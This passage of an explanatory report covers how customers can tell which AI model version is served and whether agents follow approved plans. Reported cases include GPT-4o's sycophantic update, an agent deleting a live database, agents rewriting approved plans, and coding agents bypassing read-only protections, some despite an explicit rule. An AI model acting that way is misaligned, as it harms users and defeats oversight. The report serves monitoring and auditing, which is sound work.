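| Routing | Another model answers after a refusal | No |
| Host | A cloud company adds its own content filter | No |

Storing a model's weights at lower precision saves memory, but the rounding can change some answers. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 60 at 4 bits. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model. It listed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision.

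Safety filters are often programs separate from the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, has classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request produces a normal reply marked as a refusal, and the customer can usually get an answer by sending the request to another Claude model. Anthropic says that Claude apps do this automatically by default and label the reply with the model that wrote it, while API customers must set it up themselves. If the filter became stricter, the second model would write more of the answers, even though neither model's weights had changed.

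Hosts also differ in what they add to a model and how long they offer it. Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. An approval record should therefore name the host as well as the model.

### Telling a snapshot from an alias

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID stay the same, and that any update gets a new ID. The promise does not cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word). Changes to these can cause "minor differences in observable behavior", and Anthropic says they are the most likely explanation when a model starts to act differently under the same ID.

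A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated version. OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot, but says the name moved to a newer model four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. It recommends other models for production use.

An alias doesn't always switch to a new model version on the day it is released. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, a documentation page from 2025, gave a typical delay of a week. In the OpenAI forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user complained that the alias gpt-4o still didn't point to a snapshot released six months earlier. So a customer who relies on an alias can't tell from release dates which model answered in a given week.

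DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, served ten successive releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall, who traced them from its release notes. The first was a version of V2 in May 2024 and the tenth was V3.2 in December 2025. Two of the changes came a week apart. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists an eleventh model, V4-Flash, in April 2026, and gives 24 July 2026 as the end date for the name. DeepSeek published each version and date, so the updates weren't silent, but a program that called deepseek-chat would have kept working through all of them.

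Even the more specific name deepseek-v4-flash did not identify a fixed model version. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek began serving a retrained model under that name. On 10 September, the company retired that model and temporarily routed requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts that serve models from several developers. The providers' scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether customers can pin an exact version and how much notice they get before a model is retired. The providers' mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points (44%), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

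| What the provider makes public | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such in the changelog | 2 |
| The exact snapshot that the safety tests covered | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to link a served response to a published evaluation | 0 |

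OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't connect the two sets of names, so a manager who has approved the dated snapshot can't tell whether the published results describe it.

Anthropic was the partial exception. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, but some dangerous-capability figures are the highest result across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This maximum is a cautious figure, but it isn't a measurement of the released model and may overstate its danger.

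The last row is zero because Abraham and Bucknall used a strict criterion. They gave credit only for a public way to verify that the served weights, system prompt and filters are the ones the provider evaluated, and none of the nine offered one. Without it, a customer who sees the name claude-opus-4-7 in a response can match it to the report on Opus 4.7, but has to trust that the name is accurate.

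The seven hosts were assessed on four criteria of their own. Six met three of them, and Fireworks AI met two. Replicate had the strongest versioning, with a content hash for each version and continued access to older ones. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit the same. Customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the files the hash identifies, but the hash does protect them in the more ordinary case where a host puts a new version behind an old name.

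One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list, which limited what the rater could inspect. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a provider with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. The study's evidence of change under a stable name comes from aliases and from differences between hosts. It does not show that any provider changed the weights behind a snapshot.

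*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reported a similar result for 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). A provider passed if it named the version it had evaluated, showed customers which version answered them, and explained which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit earlier safety claims. None met all three conditions. Both studies relied on public documentation, probably from many of the same companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measurements would be.

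The ICML paper also reports four small tests on live systems:

- One looked at answers that steer the user elsewhere for safety reasons without refusing.
- One compared different endpoints (network addresses) that serve DeepSeek V3.
- One compared languages within a single deployment.
- One repeated requests over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness.

Behaviour could vary in each of these respects, but the researchers could not determine the cause. Differences between languages don't indicate an update, since an unchanged model can perform better in some languages than in others. But they matter to the manager in the example, whose 200 test invoices may all have been in English.

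### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

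The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

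By Sunday the company could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people using "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT got the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and then the old one again.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes included too little detail about the changes. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. But a customer still can't tie an approval of ChatGPT to a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used.

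### Faults under unchanged names

In the summer of 2025, two bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first from 5 August to 4 September. It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and its impact grew from 29 August. The second ran from 26 August to 5 September and affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3. The log lists the API among the affected services, so choosing a model snapshot would not have protected a customer.

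Customers first got these dates on 9 September, after Anthropic had fixed both bugs. Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs, and that it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand. The log doesn't give the causes or the exact share of requests affected, so customers could tell when answers were suspect but not which ones to recheck.

A comparable case followed in spring 2026 in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

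1. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It announced this inside the product and reversed it on 7 April.
2. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful, until a fix on 10 April.
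3. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The API was unaffected. An approval that named only "Claude Code with Opus 4.6" would have matched throughout, even though the agent behaved differently. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

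On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, it fixed a bug in how both models received images through the API, but kept the model names the same. OpenAI advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. If the invoice company had tested one of these models on 23 September, it would have tested a system that read scans worse than the one it used from 25 September on.

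### Why providers update in place

That fix also shows why a strict freeze would be a bad rule. Customers who had just approved the model would have had to switch to a new model name to escape a fault that few of them would have wanted to keep. Providers' other reasons for making changes include shorter waits in Claude Code, improvements to personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, and letting existing programs keep working without an edit at DeepSeek. These changes mostly benefit customers who want the best current service. A customer who has to defend a test result needs the earlier version to remain in place, or at least a dated notice when it changes.

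Providers also retire versions, and would have to even if they never changed one. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to free capacity for new ones. It preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to offer those models again. OpenAI cited reliability and simpler model selection in an email that a customer posted as *Deprecation notice*.

### A procedure for buyers

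A customer can't see every layer, but can record enough to notice many changes and to know which approvals they affect.

1. Choose a snapshot, and find the sentence in the provider's documentation that promises it won't change. If the provider offers only an alias, the record should say so, and the approval should expire on a fixed date.
2. Record everything else that the customer controls or can see: the host, the region, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, any fallback model and, for a finished product, its version number.
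3. Log two names for every request, the model the program asked for and the one the response reports. Inspect, an evaluation tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, does this when a fallback model answers. If the two names differ, the program can hold back the answer or mark it for review.
4. Assign someone to read the provider's changelog and incident page. Only two of the nine providers in the scorecard published a changelog that software can read, so this often takes a person.
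5. Keep the test cases and the answers from the day of approval, both for checking the served model later and for comparing it with a replacement.

The returned model name comes from the provider. It reveals a moved alias or a fallback if the provider reports them, but it would not have revealed Anthropic's 2025 bugs or OpenAI's image fix. Finding such changes requires statistical tests on the model's answers.

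Buyers should also read the terms of service before they hire an outside tester. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either outright, as Cohere does, or through clauses on competing products that could cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test replacement models on their own tasks, so a buyer's private tests of their models are unlikely to be a problem. The risk is greater for an auditor who wants to publish a comparison.

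### When the approved version retires

When a provider retires a model, approvals of that model end on a date the provider chooses. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched the model off on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name. The whole notice period could fall between two meetings of a risk committee that meets once a quarter.

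OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less. Preview models may get only about two weeks. The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026 after six months' notice. But the snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter period in its list. A buyer should use the promised notice only as an estimate for planning and check the actual dates.

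A program can do part of that checking by requesting OpenAI's list of models, which includes an optional `shutdown_date` field. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API about upcoming retirements, but tells those who use a cloud platform not to rely on an email. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages. A chatbot and an API can also follow different schedules. ChatGPT dropped the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, while the API is due to keep GPT-5.1 until April 2027.

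A buyer needs to know a model's retirement date and what happens to requests after it. Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, which stops the invoice tool until someone chooses another model. DeepSeek sent requests for V4 Flash to its successor, and Groq has a similar policy for some older names. Rerouting keeps the service running, but the approval was given to a different model. Stopping is safer, and a buyer can ensure it with any provider by having its own program refuse to call a model after its retirement date.

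To avoid a choice between an outage and a rushed approval, the company can approve a second model before it needs one. It runs the saved test cases through both versions and looks at the differences. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g gives the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome, estimated on the saved cases. If 9 of the 200 invoices get a different type of outcome, D is 4.5%, and someone should read those nine. Some of the differences may be improvements.

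D misses differences between versions when both reach the same outcome. For example, both may decide to pay an invoice, but the new one may read €480 as €840. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness as well, which for invoices means comparing the amount, payee and due date with the right answers. It also recommends adding new cases to the saved ones, since future invoices may not resemble past ones.

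Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity for it, and a cloud host may keep a version that its developer has retired. Another host can use different filters and numerical precision under the same model name, so the company would still need to repeat its tests. If the model is open, the company can download the weights, hash them and run them on its own machines, where the version changes only when the company changes it.

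## Testing whether a served model has changed

The company behind the invoice tool can't hash a hosted model, but it can resend the same invoices and compare the answers. An unchanged model may still give different text, because models usually pick each next word partly at random. The wording can vary even with that randomness switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to two open models through several API services and on their own machines, with the randomness off. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' machines. A customer therefore has to compare sets of answers and judge whether one unchanged model could have produced both.

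The same tests can also show whether a reseller serves the model it advertises. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that most research addresses such substitution, but a model can also change under a name that its provider considers unchanged. To detect a change since approval, the customer compares new answers with those saved on the day of approval, whereas an auditor checking for substitution compares them with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

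### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime, and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months.

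In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study showed GPT-4's behaviour had changed, not that it had lost ability. Many readers had taken the study as proof that the model was getting worse. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost every number prime and the June model called almost every number composite, so neither could tell the two apart. In a separate coding test, the June model lost marks for adding text around its code, even when the code was correct.

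The accuracy figures above come from a later revision that includes 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4 still did worse in June. The choice of numbers probably explains why the two groups disagree. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out any with a factor below 30. The March model could identify the easy composites, but the June model did not follow the instruction to reason and called 98.7% of all numbers composite.

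Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour alone can break a product that relies on the old answers.

### A test by hand

Software can compare two sets of answers by turning each answer into numbers and measuring how far apart the answers are. The *energy distance* between the sets is

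E = 2 × mean|X − Y| − mean|X − X′| − mean|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are two different answers from the first set, and Y and Y′ are two from the second. If the model hasn't changed, answers from different sets should be about as far apart as answers from the same set, so E should be close to zero.

Suppose the company asks the model four times to describe one invoice briefly, and counts the words in each answer. On the day of approval the counts are 3, 4, 4 and 5. A month later they are 7, 8, 8 and 9. An early answer and a late one differ by 4 words on average. The six pairs of early answers differ by 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, which averages 1, and the six pairs of late answers also differ by 1 on average. So E = 2 × 4 − 1 − 1 = 6.

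A *permutation test* shows whether 6 is unusually large for an unchanged model. If the model hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight answers into two groups of four were equally likely. Swapping the 5 and the 7, for example, gives E = 2 × 3.25 − 2 − 2 = 2.5. Only the real division and the same division with the dates swapped reach 6. An unchanged model would therefore produce a value this large about 3% of the time (p = 2/70), and a test with a 5% threshold would report a change.

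Three answers per date would allow only 20 divisions, so the p-value could never fall below 0.10. Real tests use many more answers and try a random selection of the possible divisions.

### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, a service built on these two tools. Every few hours it sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all, and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It then adds up the energy distances over all prompts and runs a permutation test against a baseline.

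To test the service, the researchers hosted a model themselves, took hourly measurements and made one change at a time. The service detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the next measurement. It needed 18 measurements to detect a drop in temperature (the setting that controls randomness) from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper doesn't report how often the service misses such changes in general.

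The service also monitored several companies that host the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, it detected a change in nearly every measurement of DeepInfra's endpoint but none at Moonshot, the model's developer. In December, it flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

### Model equality testing and its limits

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the similarity of answers within the same set to the similarity of answers from different sets. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). They used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each.

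The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real change. The median power was 77.4% against models with reduced precision or a hidden watermark in their text. The test did poorly at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It always detected a swap to a different model, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%.

In summer 2024 the researchers compared the outputs of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with outputs from the weights Meta had published, and 11 differed. Some differed about as much as a different model would. Nine companies were tested, including Together AI, which Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses Liang's connection to the company and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

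Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from the same test. On three smaller models, its power to detect reduced precision stayed below 20%. When they simulated a provider that answers 20% of requests with an 8-bit version of a larger model, power fell to about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate.

Other checks on text also failed. Classifiers trained to separate the answers of original and reduced-precision models were correct about half the time. Llama 3 70B's score on a standard knowledge test differed only slightly, at 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a system prompt could make it give a false name.

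### Token probabilities and ties

Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If the probability of "yes" falls from 97% to 95%, a customer who sees these probabilities needs only enough requests to average out small fluctuations. Noticing the change from text alone would take a great many answers.

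In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent only the letter "x", requested one token and applied a permutation test to the average log probabilities. This method could detect a single step of further training. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of training that alters the weights much less.

Monitoring 189 endpoints for over four months revealed 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open models and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so it is unclear what had changed. The method also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which were just 23% of those that could be contacted on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

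*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from the tokens a model returns. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output, so that the model alternates between them even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one token disappears from the answers. Three samples from an even tie will all be the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½³) even if the model hasn't changed, so the method combines five prompts.

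Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, which recorded that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters now went to a different model with 14 billion.

### Telling substitution from honest differences

Honest hosts run the same model with different settings, which can look like substitution. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% for each of 26 honest endpoints. The auditor needs a copy of the model's weights, so the test can't check closed models such as Claude.

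Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, cover closed models too. They repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. With 250 requests per audit, they could tell 16 current models apart in nearly all cases. They tested detection only where the substitute answered every request.

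The table gives the costs each team reported. The two yearly figures are for hourly checks at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The test by Gao and colleagues would cost $146 a year on that schedule.

| Method | What it needs | Reported cost | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gao and colleagues | Text | Under $1 per audit | 16-bit against 32-bit weights; small shares of substituted answers |
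| Token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | Probabilities | $0.14 a year | Light further training |
| Tied tokens, Chauvin and colleagues | Text | $2.20 a year | About 22% of endpoints, where it finds no usable ties |
| Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues | Text | 800 short requests per measurement | Slow to notice a small temperature change |
| *API-TAIL* | Text and the model's weights | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor per audit | The model's previous release, in one setting |
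| Favourite options, Miao and colleagues | Text and a trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Can mistake changed settings for a changed model |

In practice, a change may affect only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the MMD test was already useless when a model with 8-bit weights answered 20% of requests. The bug may have altered answers more than 8-bit weights do, which would make it easier to detect.

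### How many test cases, and how many false alarms

These tests show that answers differ, but the invoice company mainly wants to know whether they got worse. Suppose the model read 94% of invoices correctly at approval, and the company wants to detect a fall to 90%. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.04² ≈ 720 invoices.

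The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The invoices must be independent, so sending 72 invoices ten times each doesn't count as sending 720. With the manager's 200 invoices, the test would detect this fall only about 31% of the time. It would reach 80% power only for a fall to about 85.5%.

The formula assumes different invoices on each date. If the company reuses invoices, it can count those whose result changed, and it usually needs a smaller sample. If 5% went from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 290 invoices would be enough.

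Frequent testing increases the number of false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 3.7 false alarms a year (365 × 0.01) on a model that never changes, and the chance of a year without any is under 3%. Repeating the test on fresh answers after each alarm would reduce this to about one false alarm in 27 years if the two tests were independent. They aren't fully independent when both use the same saved baseline answers, because an unrepresentative baseline makes every later test more likely to raise an alarm. A large baseline helps, and Miao and colleagues collect 1,000 answers per question for theirs. Stability Monitor accumulates evidence over successive measurements instead of judging each day separately, using a method designed for repeated testing.

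### What an alarm or a pass means

The most sensitive tests will detect many changes that don't matter to the customer. Parasail's change of hardware set off an alarm, and a single step of training can too. Gao and colleagues found that the distance they measured between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the endpoints' scores on a coding test differed. A cheap daily test is therefore best used to trigger a rerun of the saved invoices, and the score on those helps the company decide whether it needs a new approval.

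A changed model can also pass if the test is too weak or measures the wrong things. A test of the first token can miss a change that only shortens answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures tendencies such as refusing harmful requests and, when it finds no change, reports how large a change it could have missed. In its experiments, a single overall score would have missed a change concentrated in a few of those tendencies.

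Passing a test also doesn't prove which model is running. A provider could recognise test prompts, send them to the genuine model and answer everyone else with a cheaper one. It could easily spot a public benchmark or the single letter "x" sent every hour. Prompts that resemble the customer's ordinary requests are harder to spot, but a provider could still route a share of all traffic to the cheaper model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to users reliably detects substitution by a determined provider.

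### Attestation and proofs of inference

Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that runs programs in isolation from the rest of the machine. In *remote attestation*, the chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, and the customer compares that hash with the expected one. If the hash also covers the model's weights and configuration, the customer can put it in the approval record and compare later hashes with it.

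The hardware exists. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Nvidia has offered this mode on its H100 processors since June 2024. Measurements of the cost vary with the setup:

- Cai and colleagues lost 15% of throughput on an H100 when it handled one request at a time, but under 3% with 64 at once.
- Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, shrinking as the load grew.
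- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai.

Adoption is therefore a bigger obstacle than cost. Providers have to offer attestation and publish hashes that customers can link to a tested model. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard did this. These environments also aren't designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine, and a provider running its own data centre has that access.

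*NanoZK* (2026) describes a cryptographic scheme that doesn't require trust in the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that uniquely identifies them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced it. A customer who recorded the commitment at approval could detect any later change to the weights.

Such proofs are still too slow for everyday use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own protocol takes milliseconds, but its proof is several megabytes and its guarantee is weaker. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks only a sample of the model's layers and still needed about 95 seconds for a model with 1.1 billion weights, although one proof can cover several requests.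 *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026), a design for commercial APIs, reduces the work by checking a sample of the calculations and skipping weights that a request doesn't use. For now, proofs that take minutes are better suited to occasional audits and high-stakes decisions, the uses *NanoZK* proposes, than to checking every invoice.

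## Comparing an agent's actions with the plan a person approved

An agent can depart from the plan its user approved even if its underlying model hasn't changed since a company tested it. A hash can confirm that the plan's text hasn't changed since approval, but checking whether the agent followed the plan requires comparing it with a log of the agent's actions.

### What accepting a plan permits

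*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the *plan mode* in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent first explores the code, then drafts a plan of which files it will change and how. The developer can ask for revisions, or in some tools edit the plan directly, before the agent changes any files.

In Claude Code, the user chooses how much freedom the agent gets when accepting the plan. *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, lists three ways to accept:

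| Option | What then runs without a question |
|---|---|
| Approve and start in auto mode | Any action that an automated check considers safe |
| Approve and accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the working directory, including deletion |
| Approve and manually review each edit | No file edits |

These options permit kinds of actions rather than the specific steps in the plan. A user who accepts a plan to change two files and chooses "accept edits" also lets the agent change or delete other files in the same directory.

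Anthropic said in a 22 October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several paid plans. In this mode, an automated check blocks risky actions, and Claude looks for another way to do the task. But the plan the person approved may not include that alternative, and it may not include an action the check allows as safe.

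According to Command Code's *Plan Mode and Auto-Accept Mode*, the coding agent can't change files or run shell commands in plan mode. In the default mode, it asks before each file edit and command. In auto-accept mode, it does both without asking.

### Six kinds of deviation

Suppose the bookkeeper accepts this plan from an assistant:

- A: Open the October invoices in the shared folder.
- B: Copy each payee and amount into a new spreadsheet.
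- C: Mark the duplicates in the spreadsheet.
- D: Check the total against the suppliers' October statements.
- E: Email the spreadsheet to the bookkeeper.

The assistant can depart from it in six ways.

| Deviation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Added step | Deletes the duplicate invoices from the folder |
| Omitted step | Emails the spreadsheet without checking the total |
| Changed target | Emails the spreadsheet to a supplier |
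| Changed order | Emails the spreadsheet, then checks the total |
| Step read too widely | Marks duplicates in every spreadsheet in the folder |
| Rewritten plan | Changes step E to "email each supplier" and follows the new text |

A changed target can be the most destructive of these. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups.

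If an agent rewrites its plan after a person approves it, the change is easy to miss because the agent's actions match the new version. In Claude Code, for example, the plan is an ordinary text file that the agent writes. Software should therefore keep a copy of the approved plan where the agent can't edit it, and compare the log of the agent's actions with that copy.

### When a step proves impossible

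Some departures from the plan are unavoidable. If a supplier hasn't sent its October statement, the assistant can't complete step D. It can stop or propose another way to check the total. The departure counts as necessary replanning if the log shows that the step really failed and the assistant tells the bookkeeper before doing anything that depends on that step. If the assistant skips the check and sends the email anyway, that still counts as an omitted step.

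An agent can also mistake a restriction for an obstacle to work around. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions, with another model playing the user and supplying the results of commands. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that was read-only. The three models tested got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

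That result is ambiguous, since a programmer might also assume that the file's permissions were wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra never bypassed the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

### Scoring deviation with alignment

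*Process mining* studies how work actually proceeds, using the event logs of an organisation's software. One of its techniques, *conformance checking*, compares a log with the intended process (*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, 2025). *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes *alignment* as the state of the art. An alignment matches the log to the plan in the way that needs the fewest changes to make them agree.

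Suppose the plan is A B C D E and the assistant does A B X C E:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A | B | – | C | D | E |
| Actions | A | B | X | C | – | E |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The added step X and the omitted step D cost 1 each, so the total is 2. In the worst case nothing matches: the assistant omits all five planned steps and takes five unplanned actions, at a cost of 10. As *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) notes, the cost can be converted into a *fitness* between 0 and 1. Here it is

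fitness = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

Severity does not affect the score. The fitness is 0.8 whether X is opening a help page or deleting the company's database. It is also 0.8 if the agent checks the total after sending the email, because the alignment counts the moved step once as omitted and once as added. In a longer plan, a single harmful action barely lowers the score. If an agent carries out a plan of 100 steps perfectly but also deletes a database, the fitness is 1 − 1/201, or about 0.995.

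The result also depends on what the log records. If an entry contains only "send email", an email to the wrong person matches step E and the fitness is 1. The alignment can detect the changed target only if the entry includes the recipient.

One remedy is to penalize some mismatches more than others. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025), which applies alignment to the reasoning of language models, assigns a penalty to each mismatch. If an unplanned deletion has a penalty of 100 and every other mismatch still has a penalty of 1, the example's total penalty is 101 out of a possible 109, and its fitness falls to 0.07. But this works only for actions that someone thought to give a higher penalty. It is safer to use fitness to find unusual runs worth reading, and a separate rule to raise an alarm at any unplanned deletion, whatever the fitness.

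A person or program has to decide which actions in the log carry out which steps before calculating a score. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), two people judged 100 runs of simulated household tasks, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule-based program agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. Small differences in fitness between runs may therefore reflect how someone matched the actions to the steps.

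### How often agents follow plans

Oota and colleagues had three models write plans and then carry them out with a general-purpose agent program that received each plan as text. A run counted as faithful if the agent completed all the checkable steps in order. The ranges span the results for the three models.

| Tasks | Faithful runs |
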